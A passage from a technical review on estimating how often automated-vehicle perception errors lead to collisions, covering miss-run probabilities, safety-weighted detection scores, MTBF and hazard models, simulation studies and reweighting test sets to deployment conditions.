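Salay and colleagues use the pattern in the second row because the approach can last at most 55 frames. This choice is cautious because the pattern includes harmless cases, such as two separate runs of nine misses.

In KITTI frames with a car directly ahead, PointPillars missed that car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error raises these rates to upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%. At these limits, if frames are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. Weighting these probabilities by how often each kind of scene occurs gives about 1 in 10,000 per approach to a stopped car.

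Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the data but contribute nearly nine tenths of the total estimate. This is because the data include too few crowded frames to establish a tight limit, not because the detector performed worse in them. More data would probably lower the estimate without any change to the detector.

The assumption that errors are independent between frames has the opposite effect, making the calculated probability too low, and may matter much more. Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable for typical cars, but if the detector misses an unusual car once, it is likely to keep missing it. Rain may cause separate errors in each frame, while a surface that reflects laser light poorly causes the same error every time. If one stopped car in a thousand were invisible to the detector for the whole approach, these cars alone would raise the probability to ten times the calculated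 1 in 10,000. The group plans to use separate formulas for typical and unusual cars.

Such formulas would require knowing which conditions cause errors. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) train a monitor that groups data by weather, type of street, time of day and image contrast, and calculate the share of perception errors in each group. A car can also run the monitor while driving to recognise conditions in which its detector is unreliable. The shares help locate the errors but do not give the length of each run of misses.

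### Scores that weight errors by danger

Another approach keeps the form of a benchmark score but gives dangerous objects more weight. The simplest weight is a yes-or-no filter. *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch et al., 2022) uses time to collision (TTC) to select potentially dangerous interactions between the car and a pedestrian, taking the worst case over the ways people might move. It then checks whether the detector found the pedestrian. The paper applies this filter to RetinaNet, an image detector, on recorded drives from the Argoverse dataset, and reports dangerous misses that remained even after tracking. Two networks with comparable ordinary performance also differed significantly in their number of critical scenarios.

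Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, use a graded weight instead. They assume that the car and the object both keep their present velocity, and calculate three quantities: the current distance between them, how close they will come to each other, and how long that will take. Each quantity x has a limit Z, chosen by the user, and is converted to a value between 0 and 1:

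κ = max(0, 1 − (x/Z)²).

The weight of the object combines the three values:

weight = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_closest approach)(1 − κ_time).

Suppose the limits are 30 metres for distance, 20 metres for closest approach and 8 seconds for the time until closest approach. A car that is 15 metres away and will pass within 4 metres in 2 seconds has values of 0.75, 0.96 and 0.94, which give a weight of 0.999. A car that is 24 metres away and driving away has a weight of 0.36, based only on its distance. If the detector finds only the second car, its ordinary recall is 50%, but its safety-weighted recall is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.999), or 26%.

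One drawback of the formula is that it gives every object on an exact collision course a weight of 1, whatever the distance and time, because the closest approach is zero. A car 50 metres ahead on such a course therefore counts as no less urgent than one 5 metres ahead.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of limits. The weighted ranking differed from the unweighted one in 567 combinations when a detected box had to be within 0.5 metres of the true position, and in 1,425 when it could be up to 4 metres away. In some of the weighted rankings, the detector with the highest average precision was no longer first. The choice of detector can therefore depend on the weights, but the comparison does not establish which ranking better predicts crashes. Better evidence for weighting comes from simulation studies by Schreier and colleagues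 and by Liao and colleagues, in which weighted scores had a higher correlation with collisions than unweighted ones.

Two further scores account for the severity of a crash. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, the Comprehensive Safety Metric, which dates from a 2020 conference. It treats a missed object as safety-critical if the object will come closer than its RSS safe distance within slightly more than the time the car needs to stop. It then multiplies the whole frame's score by a factor based on the worst such miss: 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it risks minor injuries, 0.5 if it risks serious ones and 0 if it would probably kill someone.

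In one KITTI scene, with the recorded speeds increased to create a collision course, the detector found five of nine objects (56% recall) and raised no false alarms (100% precision). Its safety score was 0 because one of the objects it missed was a cyclist in danger. In a simulated motorway scene, the detector RRC found only 4% of objects and YOLOv3 found 23%, but RRC had the higher safety score (0.19 against 0.14) because it found more of the objects that could be involved in a collision.

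Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply two numbers for each object, its criticality and the severity of a possible collision. For vehicles, one component of criticality is

1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5))),

with the time to collision in seconds. This is 0.82 at two seconds and 0.18 at three. Other components cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. A pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres always has a criticality of 1, because people can change direction suddenly. Severity comes from statistical models of injuries in real crashes. The final score gives extra weight to the worst errors and also includes errors in lane detection.

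In one test, the detector missed a vehicle approaching a junction from the left on a collision course. The object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector found most of the other vehicles. The researchers used crash scenarios and simulated detectors whose errors they could control, so the test demonstrates how the safety score responds to a dangerous miss but doesn't measure how often real detectors make one.

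### Why a weight is not a probability

A safety score of 0.9 does not mean that the car has a 10% chance of crashing. Ceccarelli and Montecchi borrowed the formula for their weight from reliability engineering, where it gives the probability that at least one of three independent events occurs, but they write that "we do not propose probabilities". EPSM starts with probabilities and rescales them. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, its injury model gives an 80% chance of death or serious injury, which EPSM converts to a severity of 0.64. The Comprehensive Safety Metric's factors of 0.5 and 0.75 come from dividing the range between 0 and 1 into steps. None of these scores accounts for how often dangerous encounters occur in deployment.

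Ceccarelli and Montecchi offer their metrics to help engineers choose and tune detectors for a particular use, not as proof of safety, and Gamerdinger and colleagues say that their metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. The yes-or-no definitions are more useful for estimating the probability of harmful failure, because testers can count safety-relevant errors, or patterns of 14 misses, and estimate how often they occur.

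### The same error with a different planner

All these weights rest on assumptions about how the car will move. Planner-centric metrics replace some of those assumptions with an actual planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Ho, 2026) describes several. One of them, PKL, runs a learned planner on the true objects and then on the detected ones, and measures how much the two outputs differ. Task-aware risk estimation assesses the risk to the planned motion from a perception failure that the system has already detected.

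Pham Cong and Ho measure whether better perception leads to better decisions. They run the same detector at low and high resolution, pass each output to the same planner, and compare its decisions with what the true scene required. For a simple braking controller, the loss penalizes braking too little, braking unnecessarily or changing commands. The decision value of the higher resolution is how much it reduces this loss.

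Higher-resolution detection can increase the loss. In one nuScenes frame, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the lower-resolution detector had missed, but the software wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and the controller braked hard. In another frame, a bus that only the high-resolution detector found was in the car's path, and the car correctly slowed down. Under the braking controller, higher resolution changed the loss in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across several datasets and planners, between 34% and 62% of such changes were increases in loss. The same change in perception could also reduce the loss with one planner and increase it with another.

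The experiment scores each decision separately against a recorded scene, so it does not show whether the car would have recovered a moment later. In the main tests, the software also estimated positions from a single camera image, and a car with lidar would probably misplace fewer objects. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with any weight that depends only on the object and not on the planner.

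*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes tests that assume only that the planner obeys RSS, a formal set of safety rules, so they do not depend on a particular planner. The tester works out which actions RSS would allow in the scene as the system perceived it, and checks whether they are also safe in the real scene. The review also describes a graded version, incurred severity, which compares the worst outcome of actions based on the system's output with the worst outcome of actions based on a correct reference. These results apply to any planner, provided it obeys RSS.

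A stronger reply is that dependence on the planner is not a defect, since the probability of harmful failure also depends on the planner. However, developers have to repeat the analysis after changing the planner, even if the detector stays the same.

### False alarms and sudden braking

False alarms can cause rear-end collisions, but much of this work treats misses as the main danger. The Comprehensive Safety Metric applies its severity factors only to objects the detector missed. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give more weight to false alarms that appear close to the car or on a collision course, but they count them against reliability, meaning uninterrupted driving, rather than safety.

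Oboril and colleagues calculated when a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision with severe or fatal injuries on a motorway. They assumed that both cars were travelling at 130 km/h and that the false alarm made the front car brake at 8 metres per second squared. A one-second false alarm could cause such a collision only if the second car was less than 20 metres behind, or about 0.55 seconds at that speed. They concluded that false alarms matter much less than missed detections in this setting and left false alarms out of their numerical study.

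That is a good argument against worrying about a false alarm in a single frame, but a weaker one for false alarms that last. If the tracker keeps an object through eight missed frames to protect against misses, it may also keep a false object for most of a second after the detector stops reporting it. The calculation also excludes light injuries, which count as harm under a broader definition, and considers only cars following each other on a motorway.

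RSS is meant to determine who is responsible for a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the common-sense rule that a driver hit from behind is not at fault, although they allow exceptions. An analyst who counted only crashes that were the automated car's fault could therefore leave out most of those caused by false alarms, where the car brakes unnecessarily. The people in the car behind may be injured whoever is at fault, so an estimate of harm has to include them.

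Counting only misses would also favour detectors that report far too many objects. Ceccarelli and Montecchi point out that such a detector can achieve high recall, but a car using it would keep stopping unnecessarily. They therefore consider safety-weighted recall and precision together. For one of their lidar detectors, some choices of limits gave a weighted recall of at least 0.9 with a weighted precision above 0.8. The most favourable limits included only objects that were very close in space and time, which they warn may be impractical on the road.

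## How does a rate of detection errors become a rate of collisions?

A serious perception error causes a collision only if it happens at a dangerous moment. To turn an error rate into a collision rate, an analyst therefore needs to know how often errors and danger coincide. The simplest method is to measure the frequency of each separately and multiply.

### Errors multiplied by danger

Oboril and colleagues, who work at Intel and the driving-technology company Mobileye, use this method to calculate a car's mean time between failures (MTBF), counting each collision as a failure. Let λ_p be the number of perception errors per hour, and p_S the share of driving time in which such an error would cause a collision. The collision rate is then

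λ = λ_p · p_S.

The expected number of collisions per hour is the expected number of detection errors per hour, λ_p, multiplied by the chance that an error falls in a dangerous situation, p_S. This formula relies on two assumptions. Errors arrive at random, so the number of errors in an hour, X, follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ_p. Each error also has the same chance, p_S, of falling in a dangerous situation, however many errors there are. A car that makes two errors per 1,000 hours and spends 20% of its time in dangerous situations would have 0.4 collisions per 1,000 hours, a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 2,500 hours.

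Misses and false alarms are dangerous in different situations, and both the errors and the danger can vary with speed and type of road. The full model therefore adds up the products:

λ = Σ_m p_m Σ_i p_i,m Σ_t λ_p(t,m,i) · p_S(t,m,i)

Here p_m is the share of driving in setting m (such as motorways), p_i,m is the share of that driving in speed range i, and t is the type of error.

### A motorway example

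Oboril and colleagues applied the model to cars following other cars on German motorways, counting only missed detections. They identified dangerous situations using HighD, a dataset of about 150 hours of traffic filmed by drone. A situation counted as dangerous if the car ahead was braking or the time to collision was under five seconds.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in danger | Product |
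|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

In this model, 19.9% of severe misses lead to a collision. (The paper misprints the total as 0.176, the value for the middle speed range, but its results use 0.199.) The middle range contributes most to the collision rate, with 57% of the total, because cars spend much more time in it. The paper wrongly suggests that the slowest range contributes most.

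Dividing a target collision rate by 0.199 gives the error rate that a developer can allow. For one severe collision per million hours, the limit is about 5 severe misses per million hours. This limit depends on the definition of danger and on the data. In an earlier motorway study that the group cites, around 45% of situations were relevant, which would reduce the limit to 2.2. The distribution of speeds in HighD kept changing as the group added recordings, so the group does not consider the dataset representative of German motorways. HighD records human drivers, and an automated car might keep a longer distance and be in danger less often.

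The group also worked forwards from measured errors to a collision rate. They tested the lidar detector PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset and found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. The calculated collision rate depends on whether one counts frames or misses.

| Method | Errors per hour | Collisions per hour | MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting frames | 17 / 1.4 = 12.1 | 2.4 | 0.4 hours |
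| Counting misses | 3 / 1.4 = 2.1 | 0.43 | 2.3 hours |

Oboril and colleagues count frames, so their MTBF depends on how often the sensor records (they also misprint the rate as 12.1 errors per second). The Lyft data have five frames a second. At ten, the same three misses would last about 34 frames and the calculated MTBF would halve, although the car would be no more likely to crash. Counting misses instead of frames avoids this problem, but with only three misses, random variation alone gives a 95% interval for the MTBF of roughly 0.8 to 11 hours.

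Both results come from PointPillars, a 2019 detector that found only about 90% of objects in this test, so neither describes a roadworthy car. The group chose it to illustrate the method and expects a real car, with several kinds of sensor, to do much better. They used the Lyft recordings because no large enough public dataset covered motorways. Because these recordings lack detailed speeds, the group assumed that every missed car was standing still and that the car carrying the sensors was driving at the speed limit. These worst-case assumptions make more misses count as severe, and the group warns that they can bias the result.

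### Following a hazard over time

The MTBF model treats every moment as a new situation. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, instead follow each hazard from beginning to end. Their model consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them:

- The car begins in a normal state, and after a random time it meets a hazard.
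- Perception either detects the hazard at once or overlooks it.
- If it detects the hazard at once, the car usually returns to normal, but an accident is possible if the safety monitor, the software that overrides unsafe plans, fails.
- If it overlooks the hazard, it usually detects it late. Occasionally the hazard disappears by itself or causes an accident first.
- After a late detection, the car either returns to normal or has an accident.

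A separate state represents false alarms. The accident state is final, and the model calculates the probability of reaching it within a given number of hours.

The group used HighD data on hazards at speeds of 100–130 km/h, again treating a time to collision under five seconds as dangerous. Hazards lasted 4.2 seconds on average, with 18 seconds between them, so a car spends about 19% of its time in danger. This is close to the 17.6% in the MTBF model for the same speeds. The group had no suitable data for many of the other probabilities, so they tried a range of values. The table gives the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving.

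| Assumed failure | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | Almost 2% |
| Perception overlooks 5 hazards in 10,000 | About 8% |
| Safety monitor fails in 1 detected hazard per million | Over 80% |
| Safety monitor fails in 2 detected hazards per million | Almost 100% |

The monitor has such a large effect because the car meets about 160 hazards an hour, or 1.5 million in 9,100 hours, so a failure in one hazard per million causes one or two accidents in that time. If perception misses one hazard in 10,000, it misses about 150 over the same period, but the group assumed that only about 1 in 9,000 of these misses leads to an accident.

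That assumption largely determines the result. In the MTBF model, every severe miss in a dangerous situation causes a collision, which would mean 150 accidents instead of 0.016. The true number is probably in between, because many hazards that meet the five-second criterion would pass harmlessly even if the car briefly overlooked them. If one overlooked hazard in ten led to an accident, perception failures would cause about 15 accidents, ten times as many as a monitor that fails once per million hazards would cause. The model therefore does not show that the monitor matters more than perception.

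The group also varied the average time the car overlooks a hazard from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds and found no visible effect on safety. This is because, in the model, an overlooked hazard has the same chance of causing an accident however long the car overlooks it, so a longer delay only postpones the outcome by a few seconds. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, presents this as one of the less obvious findings. False alarms had no visible effect either, but the group had assumed that at most 1 in 100,000 of them would cause an accident.

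### Intersections, speed and severity

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) extended the model to eight driving states. The car is either at an intersection or between intersections, driving faster or slower than 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and braking or not. Braking at 2 metres per second squared or more indicates a hazard. Accidents above that speed threshold count as serious and the others as minor. The group used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often cars move between the states.

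They again assumed a range of failure rates and calculated the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours. The "driving policy" in this model includes the planner and the safety monitor.

| Assumed failure | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Driving policy has a failure rate of 0.00001 during hazards | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

The chance of an accident in the second row is 12 to 17 times higher than in the first, not two orders of magnitude higher as Popov and colleagues describe it. The two rows are also hard to compare because the first assumes a probability per hazard and the second assumes a rate over time. When the group combined both kinds of failure, the result depended mostly on the driving policy's failure rate, and changes in perception made little difference. This result depends on the assumption, also made in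 the earlier model, that a hazard detected late rarely causes an accident.

The results on where perception failures lead to accidents are more useful. With the same chance of overlooking a hazard in both places, serious accidents were more common between intersections than at them, while minor, low-speed accidents were more common at intersections. The group concludes that a developer should first improve detection in fast driving between intersections. This ranking depends heavily on how often hazards occur in each driving state, so developers can check it with their own driving data.

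Popov and colleagues recommend such models for early design, when a developer has to divide the permitted risk among components. The models are less useful as final proof of safety, because once a fleet has driven enough to measure its accident rate precisely, putting the same data through a model would give a less precise estimate.

Both models assume that the time until each transition follows an exponential distribution, mainly because this makes them easy to solve. In the HighD data, neither the lengths of hazards nor the gaps between them fit this distribution well. Popov points to a 1975 result by Littlewood that makes the problem less serious. If accidents are rare compared with changes of state, the accident rate is approximately

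λ = Σ λ_i · P(S_i),

where P(S_i) is the long-run share of time in state i and λ_i is the accident rate in that state. The distribution of the time spent in each state then matters only through its average.

### Testing the effect of errors in simulation

Researchers can use a simulator to test how much harm an error does, instead of assuming it. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that had to cross a one-way street between five other cars that had right of way. They altered the information passing from perception to the control software, for example by removing a car, adding a false one or delaying the data. They ran 9,661 simulations with these errors and 8,695 without. About 1% of the runs without added errors ended in a collision.

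Removing a car raised the odds of a collision to 5.2 times the level without added errors. (At such low rates, odds are almost the same as probabilities.) The results also give further reason to think that the duration of a miss matters. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Errors that lasted for a whole run raised the odds to 3.9 times the original level, compared with 2.3 times for errors that came and went, even though the software activated the lasting errors in fewer than one in five of the runs set up for them, on average.

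The experiment also offers a rough test of whether collisions increase in proportion to errors, as the MTBF formula implies.

| Probability of an error | Odds of a collision, relative to no added errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 (not significant) |
| 5% | 1.00 (not significant) |
| 10% | 2.36 |
| 25% | 3.47 |
| 50% | 8.53 |

If the extra collisions were proportional to the error probability, the result at 50% would imply a value of about 1.7 at 5%. The measured value was 1.00 (95% interval 0.64 to 1.53). Rare errors therefore seem to do less harm than the formula predicts, perhaps because the car can recover from a brief error. But the difference is modest, and the table combines many kinds of error.

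The harm also depended on which car the error affected. Removing the first car in the line or adding a false copy of it raised the odds to 6.1 times the original level, while doing the same with the third car lowered them to 0.24 times that level. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout and timing of this scenario. They tested only one junction and a simple control program, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

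### When errors and danger occur together

Multiplying the average error rate by the average danger is correct only if errors are equally likely in safe and dangerous situations. Oboril and colleagues write that error and danger "can be considered as independent". Heavy rain is a counterexample, since it can both blind the sensors and lengthen the braking distance. The following invented figures show how much this dependence can matter.

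| Conditions | Share of driving | Chance of an error | Chance of danger | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Average | | 0.00109 | 0.14 | 0.00051 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.00109 × 0.14 = 0.00015, but the true chance of an error and danger together is 0.00051, more than three times as high. The difference is the covariance between the two:

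P(error and danger) = average error × average danger + covariance.

The covariance can also be negative. Detectors are more likely to miss distant objects than near ones, so they may make fewer errors when an object is close enough to be dangerous. In that case, multiplying the averages would overestimate the risk.

The full MTBF model can avoid the problem by treating easy and hard conditions separately, as long as errors and danger are independent within each. This requires a separate error rate for each set of conditions. In the motorway example, Oboril and colleagues used the same error rate at every speed, which amounts to multiplying the averages.

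The definitions of severe misses and dangerous situations also overlap. A miss counts as severe only if the missed car is close enough to hit, and most of the dangerous situations involve a car close ahead. The chance of danger during a severe miss is therefore probably higher than the 19.9% for all driving. That chance cannot exceed 100%, so correcting for the overlap could raise the estimated collision rate by at most a factor of about five.

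The same difficulty applies to the road-hazard models. Popov and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that hazardous surroundings may be especially hard to perceive, and that perception errors may create new hazards. In the 2022 paper, they also note that the hazards a car overlooks may differ in kind and duration from those it detects immediately.

Salay and colleagues avoid the assumption of independence by using conditional probabilities. For each dangerous scenario, such as approaching a stopped car, they calculate

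P(crash) = P(scenario) · P(errors | scenario) · P(crash | scenario and errors).

The second factor is the chance of a dangerous sequence of errors in that scenario, not in driving as a whole. An analyst can estimate the third factor from simulations in which testers add such errors, or cautiously set it to 1. The total is the sum of the results for all scenarios, plus an allowance for scenarios the analyst has overlooked. For example, one American list of pre-crash scenarios covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, which leaves 0.6%. Using this figure for automated cars assumes that they crash in the same kinds of situation as human drivers.

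Salay and colleagues then divide each scenario by the conditions that affect perception, such as rain and light. How often these conditions occur can depend on the scenario. They consider it reasonable to assume that lighting is the same at intersections as elsewhere, but poor visibility from rain or snow is probably more common when the road is slippery.

Another way to avoid separate averages is to judge each error in the scene where it occurred. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* does this for several perception systems on nuScenes. Based on the braking each missed object would require, 70% to 84% were in the safe category. The remaining share is an upper limit on dangerous misses because the method does not account for lanes. Roughly 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the automated car's path.

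### Estimating safety one component at a time

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, show how separate tests of perception and of the road can support a claim about the whole car. In their example, a car drives at constant speed along a straight road where stationary obstacles sometimes appear. The expected number of collisions is

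expected number of obstacles × chance of hitting an obstacle.

This does not assume independence, because the second factor is the chance of a collision given that the car has met an obstacle.

The car brakes when perception reports an obstacle closer than a distance c, and it needs a shorter distance b to stop. Suppose c is 60 metres, b is 40 metres and perception makes ten distance estimates between the two. The car hits the obstacle only if all ten estimates are too long or perception misses it every time.

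As with runs of missed frames, the chance of ten errors in a row depends on how the errors are related. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore use two limits. To argue that a car is safe, they assume that the ten estimates are either all right or all wrong, which gives a 1% chance of a collision if each estimate has a 1% chance of error. To argue that it is unsafe, they assume that the errors are independent (a chance of 1 in 10²⁰), since a car that fails to meet its target even under this favourable assumption is almost certainly unsafe. (The chance could be lower still if an error in one frame made an error in the next less likely, but they expect the opposite.)

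Suppose that the road has fewer than one obstacle per 100 km, and that the last distance estimate before the braking point is wrong less than once in 1,000 approaches. The car then has fewer than

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 collisions per km,

or one per 100,000 km. If an analyst has 95% confidence in each of the two limits, the confidence in the result is at least 90%.

The group also calculated the data needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a car meets a stricter target of fewer than one collision per million km. An analyst could do this by showing that there is fewer than one obstacle per 1,000 km and fewer than one error per 1,000 approaches. If the true rates were half these limits, 15,922 test approaches and about 26,500 km of observed road would give each of the two tests an 80% chance of success. Showing the same thing through collision-free driving alone would take at least 2.3 million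 km. The component tests need less data because obstacles and errors are much more common than collisions.

These savings depend on whether the test obstacles resemble those on the road. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest that the perception data could come from laboratory experiments. But if obstacles were easier to see in the laboratory than on the road, the estimated collision rate would be too low, no matter how many approaches the analyst tested. The example also treats false alarms as harmless, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. To account for false alarms, they propose estimating how often the conditions that trigger them occur and how likely a false alarm is in those conditions, and separately modeling the distance and braking of the traffic behind.

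## How do the conditions of deployment change the estimate?

To apply test results to a particular fleet, an analyst has to know how often its cars will meet each kind of situation, P(x), and how likely a harmful failure is in that situation, h(x). The overall probability of harmful failure is then p = Σ h(x) · P(x).

### Building the deployment distribution

The analyst begins by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into situations. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) uses five factors with two values each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 situations: weather (clear or adverse), road (highway or urban), time (day or night), traffic (light or heavy) and speed (up to 50 km/h or above). Each further factor at least doubles the number, so twenty factors would give more than a million situations,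 most of them without any data.

The next step is to estimate how often each situation occurs. An operator with cars on the road can count situations in its fleet logs. For other cases, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest national traffic surveys, weather archives and expert judgement. They also cite a framework by Hiller and colleagues that uses OpenStreetMap, traffic counters and accident databases.

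Such records usually count hours or vehicles, but p requires shares of encounters. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it rains 10% of the time, that a robotaxi fleet drives 20% more when it rains, and that it then has half as many encounters per hour because fewer people are out walking. The share of encounters in the rain is

(0.1 × 1.2 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 6%.

Conditions also tend to occur together. In the group's example, 40% of driving is urban, and the weather is adverse in 37.5% of urban driving and 25% of highway driving, or 30% overall. Multiplying the overall shares, 40% and 30%, would suggest that 12% of driving is urban and in adverse weather, but the true share is 15%. The group avoids this error with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which, with a table of conditional probabilities for each link.

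For a realistic ODD, these tables become too large to maintain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes that engineers specify only the overall frequency of each condition and describe the dependencies as functions (such as temperature rising in summer). An algorithm then calculates the full network. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on driverless trains, but it would work the same way for cars.

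The frequencies are themselves uncertain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine an initial belief with observations:

estimated share = (m·y + k) / (m + n).

Here y is the share the analyst expected, k is the number of times the situation occurred in n observations, and m is the number of observations the initial belief counts for. Suppose the analyst expected 5% of drives to be on rainy urban nights, but only 2 of 100 observed drives were. If m is between 5 and 20, the range in the group's example, the estimate is between 2.1% and 2.5%. This range reflects only the uncertainty about m. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 0.2% to 7.0%, and the real uncertainty is larger because rainy days tend to cluster.

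### Comparing a test set with the road

With these estimates, an analyst can measure how well a test set matches the deployment distribution. One measure that the group uses is the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|,

where Q(x) is the share of the test set in situation x. D is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no situation in common.

The group applied this measure to 1,600 artificial scenarios that deliberately over-represent difficult conditions, with adverse weather, for example, given 1.4 times its normal weight. They report a distance of at most 0.0045 and conclude that the scenarios are highly representative. However, they appear to have used the scenarios' own frequencies as their observations of real driving, which would mean they mostly compared the test set with itself. The probabilities and weights in the paper give a distance of about 0.11 between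 the scenarios and the group's initial belief about deployment. The measure is sound, but P(x) has to come from data separate from the test set.

Even a small distance D can matter when failures are rare. If a test set has the wrong mix of situations but the right failure probability for each one, the error in p can be as large as D multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure probabilities. In the table of invented figures at the start of this report, harmful misses ranged from 2 per million encounters on dry days to 150 per million on rainy nights. A distance of 0.005 could change the total of 10 per million by at most 0.74 per million. But if the ODD also included dense fog with a failure probability of 1 in 100, the same distance could change the total by 50 per million.

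### Reweighting an existing test set

A test set with the wrong mix of classes can still be useful. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86%. If the classifier is used on four cats for every three dogs, roughly the ratio in Germany, its accuracy will be 90.7%. Both testers could have found this by weighting their results for cats and dogs in that ratio.

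Importance weighting applies this idea to each test case. A case in situation x has the weight

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

and the estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed cases divided by the number of all cases. In the first tester's set, each dog has a weight of 4.3 and each cat 0.63.

Weighting works only if the system fails as often in a given situation during testing as it does in deployment. If "rain" means drizzle in the test set and downpours on the road, weighting cannot correct the difference. If Q(x) is zero, the test set also has no cases of situation x to weight, and if Q(x) is very small, the estimate depends heavily on a few cases with very large weights.

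### Recall in different weather and light

CUBICS, Herd and colleagues' method for estimating failure separately for each situation, shows how little data there can be. The group trained the image detector YOLOv12-Large on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images. They sorted the 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day and counted how many of the labelled people the detector found.

| Conditions | People | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
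|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 65–66% |
| Clear, day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 64–66% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 22.7% | 8–45% |

CUBICS estimates recall in fog at 25%, or 6 detections out of 24, which includes one detection and one miss from the prior. A more pessimistic or optimistic prior gives an estimate between 21.7% and 28.3%, but changes the estimate for clear days by only 0.04 percentage points. The method also needs correct weather labels. In a test, deliberately labeling even a small share of the clear-day results as fog visibly raised the estimate for fog.

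The exact 95% confidence interval for recall, given 5 detections in 22, is 7.8% to 45.4%. If the true recall were 7.8%, there would be a 2.5% chance of five or more detections, and if it were 45.4%, a 2.5% chance of five or fewer. The whole interval is below the detector's average recall of 65%, so the detector almost certainly performs worse in fog at dawn or dusk. But the estimate is imprecise, and the detector could find almost half of the people in these conditions or fewer than one in twelve. The calculation assumes that the 22 results are independent, which is doubtful if several of these people were in the same image.

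Suppose an operator on a foggy coast expects 5% of the people its cars meet to be in such fog. Only 22 of the 24,650 people in the validation set (0.09%) are, so each of them gets a weight of 56. The reweighted recall is 63%. Uncertainty about those 22 people alone gives this figure a range 1.9 percentage points wide, compared with 1.1 points for the other 24,628 people. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², a standard measure of the loss of information, falls from 24,650 to about 6,650.

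The problem is worse for harmful failures because they are so rare that 22 encounters will almost certainly include none, even in very dangerous conditions. The estimated risk in fog would then be zero, and giving fog a large weight would not change that.

### The 21-fold gap in uncertainty

CUBICS also states its uncertainty about each estimate as a number, u. For n observations,

u = 2 / (n + 2).

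Pooling all 24,650 people gives u = 0.00008. Combining the separate estimates for each situation gives the same recall but a u of 0.00174, 21 times as high. Herd and colleagues explain that the pooled figure does not reflect the lack of data in rare situations or the uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

A 21-fold increase in u, to 0.00174, would make the 95% interval only about five times as wide, from about ±0.6 to ±2.8 percentage points. A u of 0.00174 is equivalent to about 1,150 observations.

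Much of the gap probably comes from dividing up the data. If u is calculated separately for K situations, its average, weighted by the number of people in each, is about K times the pooled value. The paper's five kinds of weather and three times of day make 15 situations, so the average u would be about 15 times as high even if recall were the same in all of them. Ordinary statistics would still give an interval of about ±0.6 points for the average over BDD100K's own conditions. The separate estimates are most useful to an operator whose conditions differ from the benchmark's.

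The combined estimate equals the pooled recall, so its mix of conditions appears to come from the validation set. The estimate therefore describes BDD100K, not a particular fleet. Recall also counts distant people who are in no danger from the car, so to estimate p by the same method, an analyst would have to count encounters and harmful failures instead of people and misses.

### The same weather affects detectors differently

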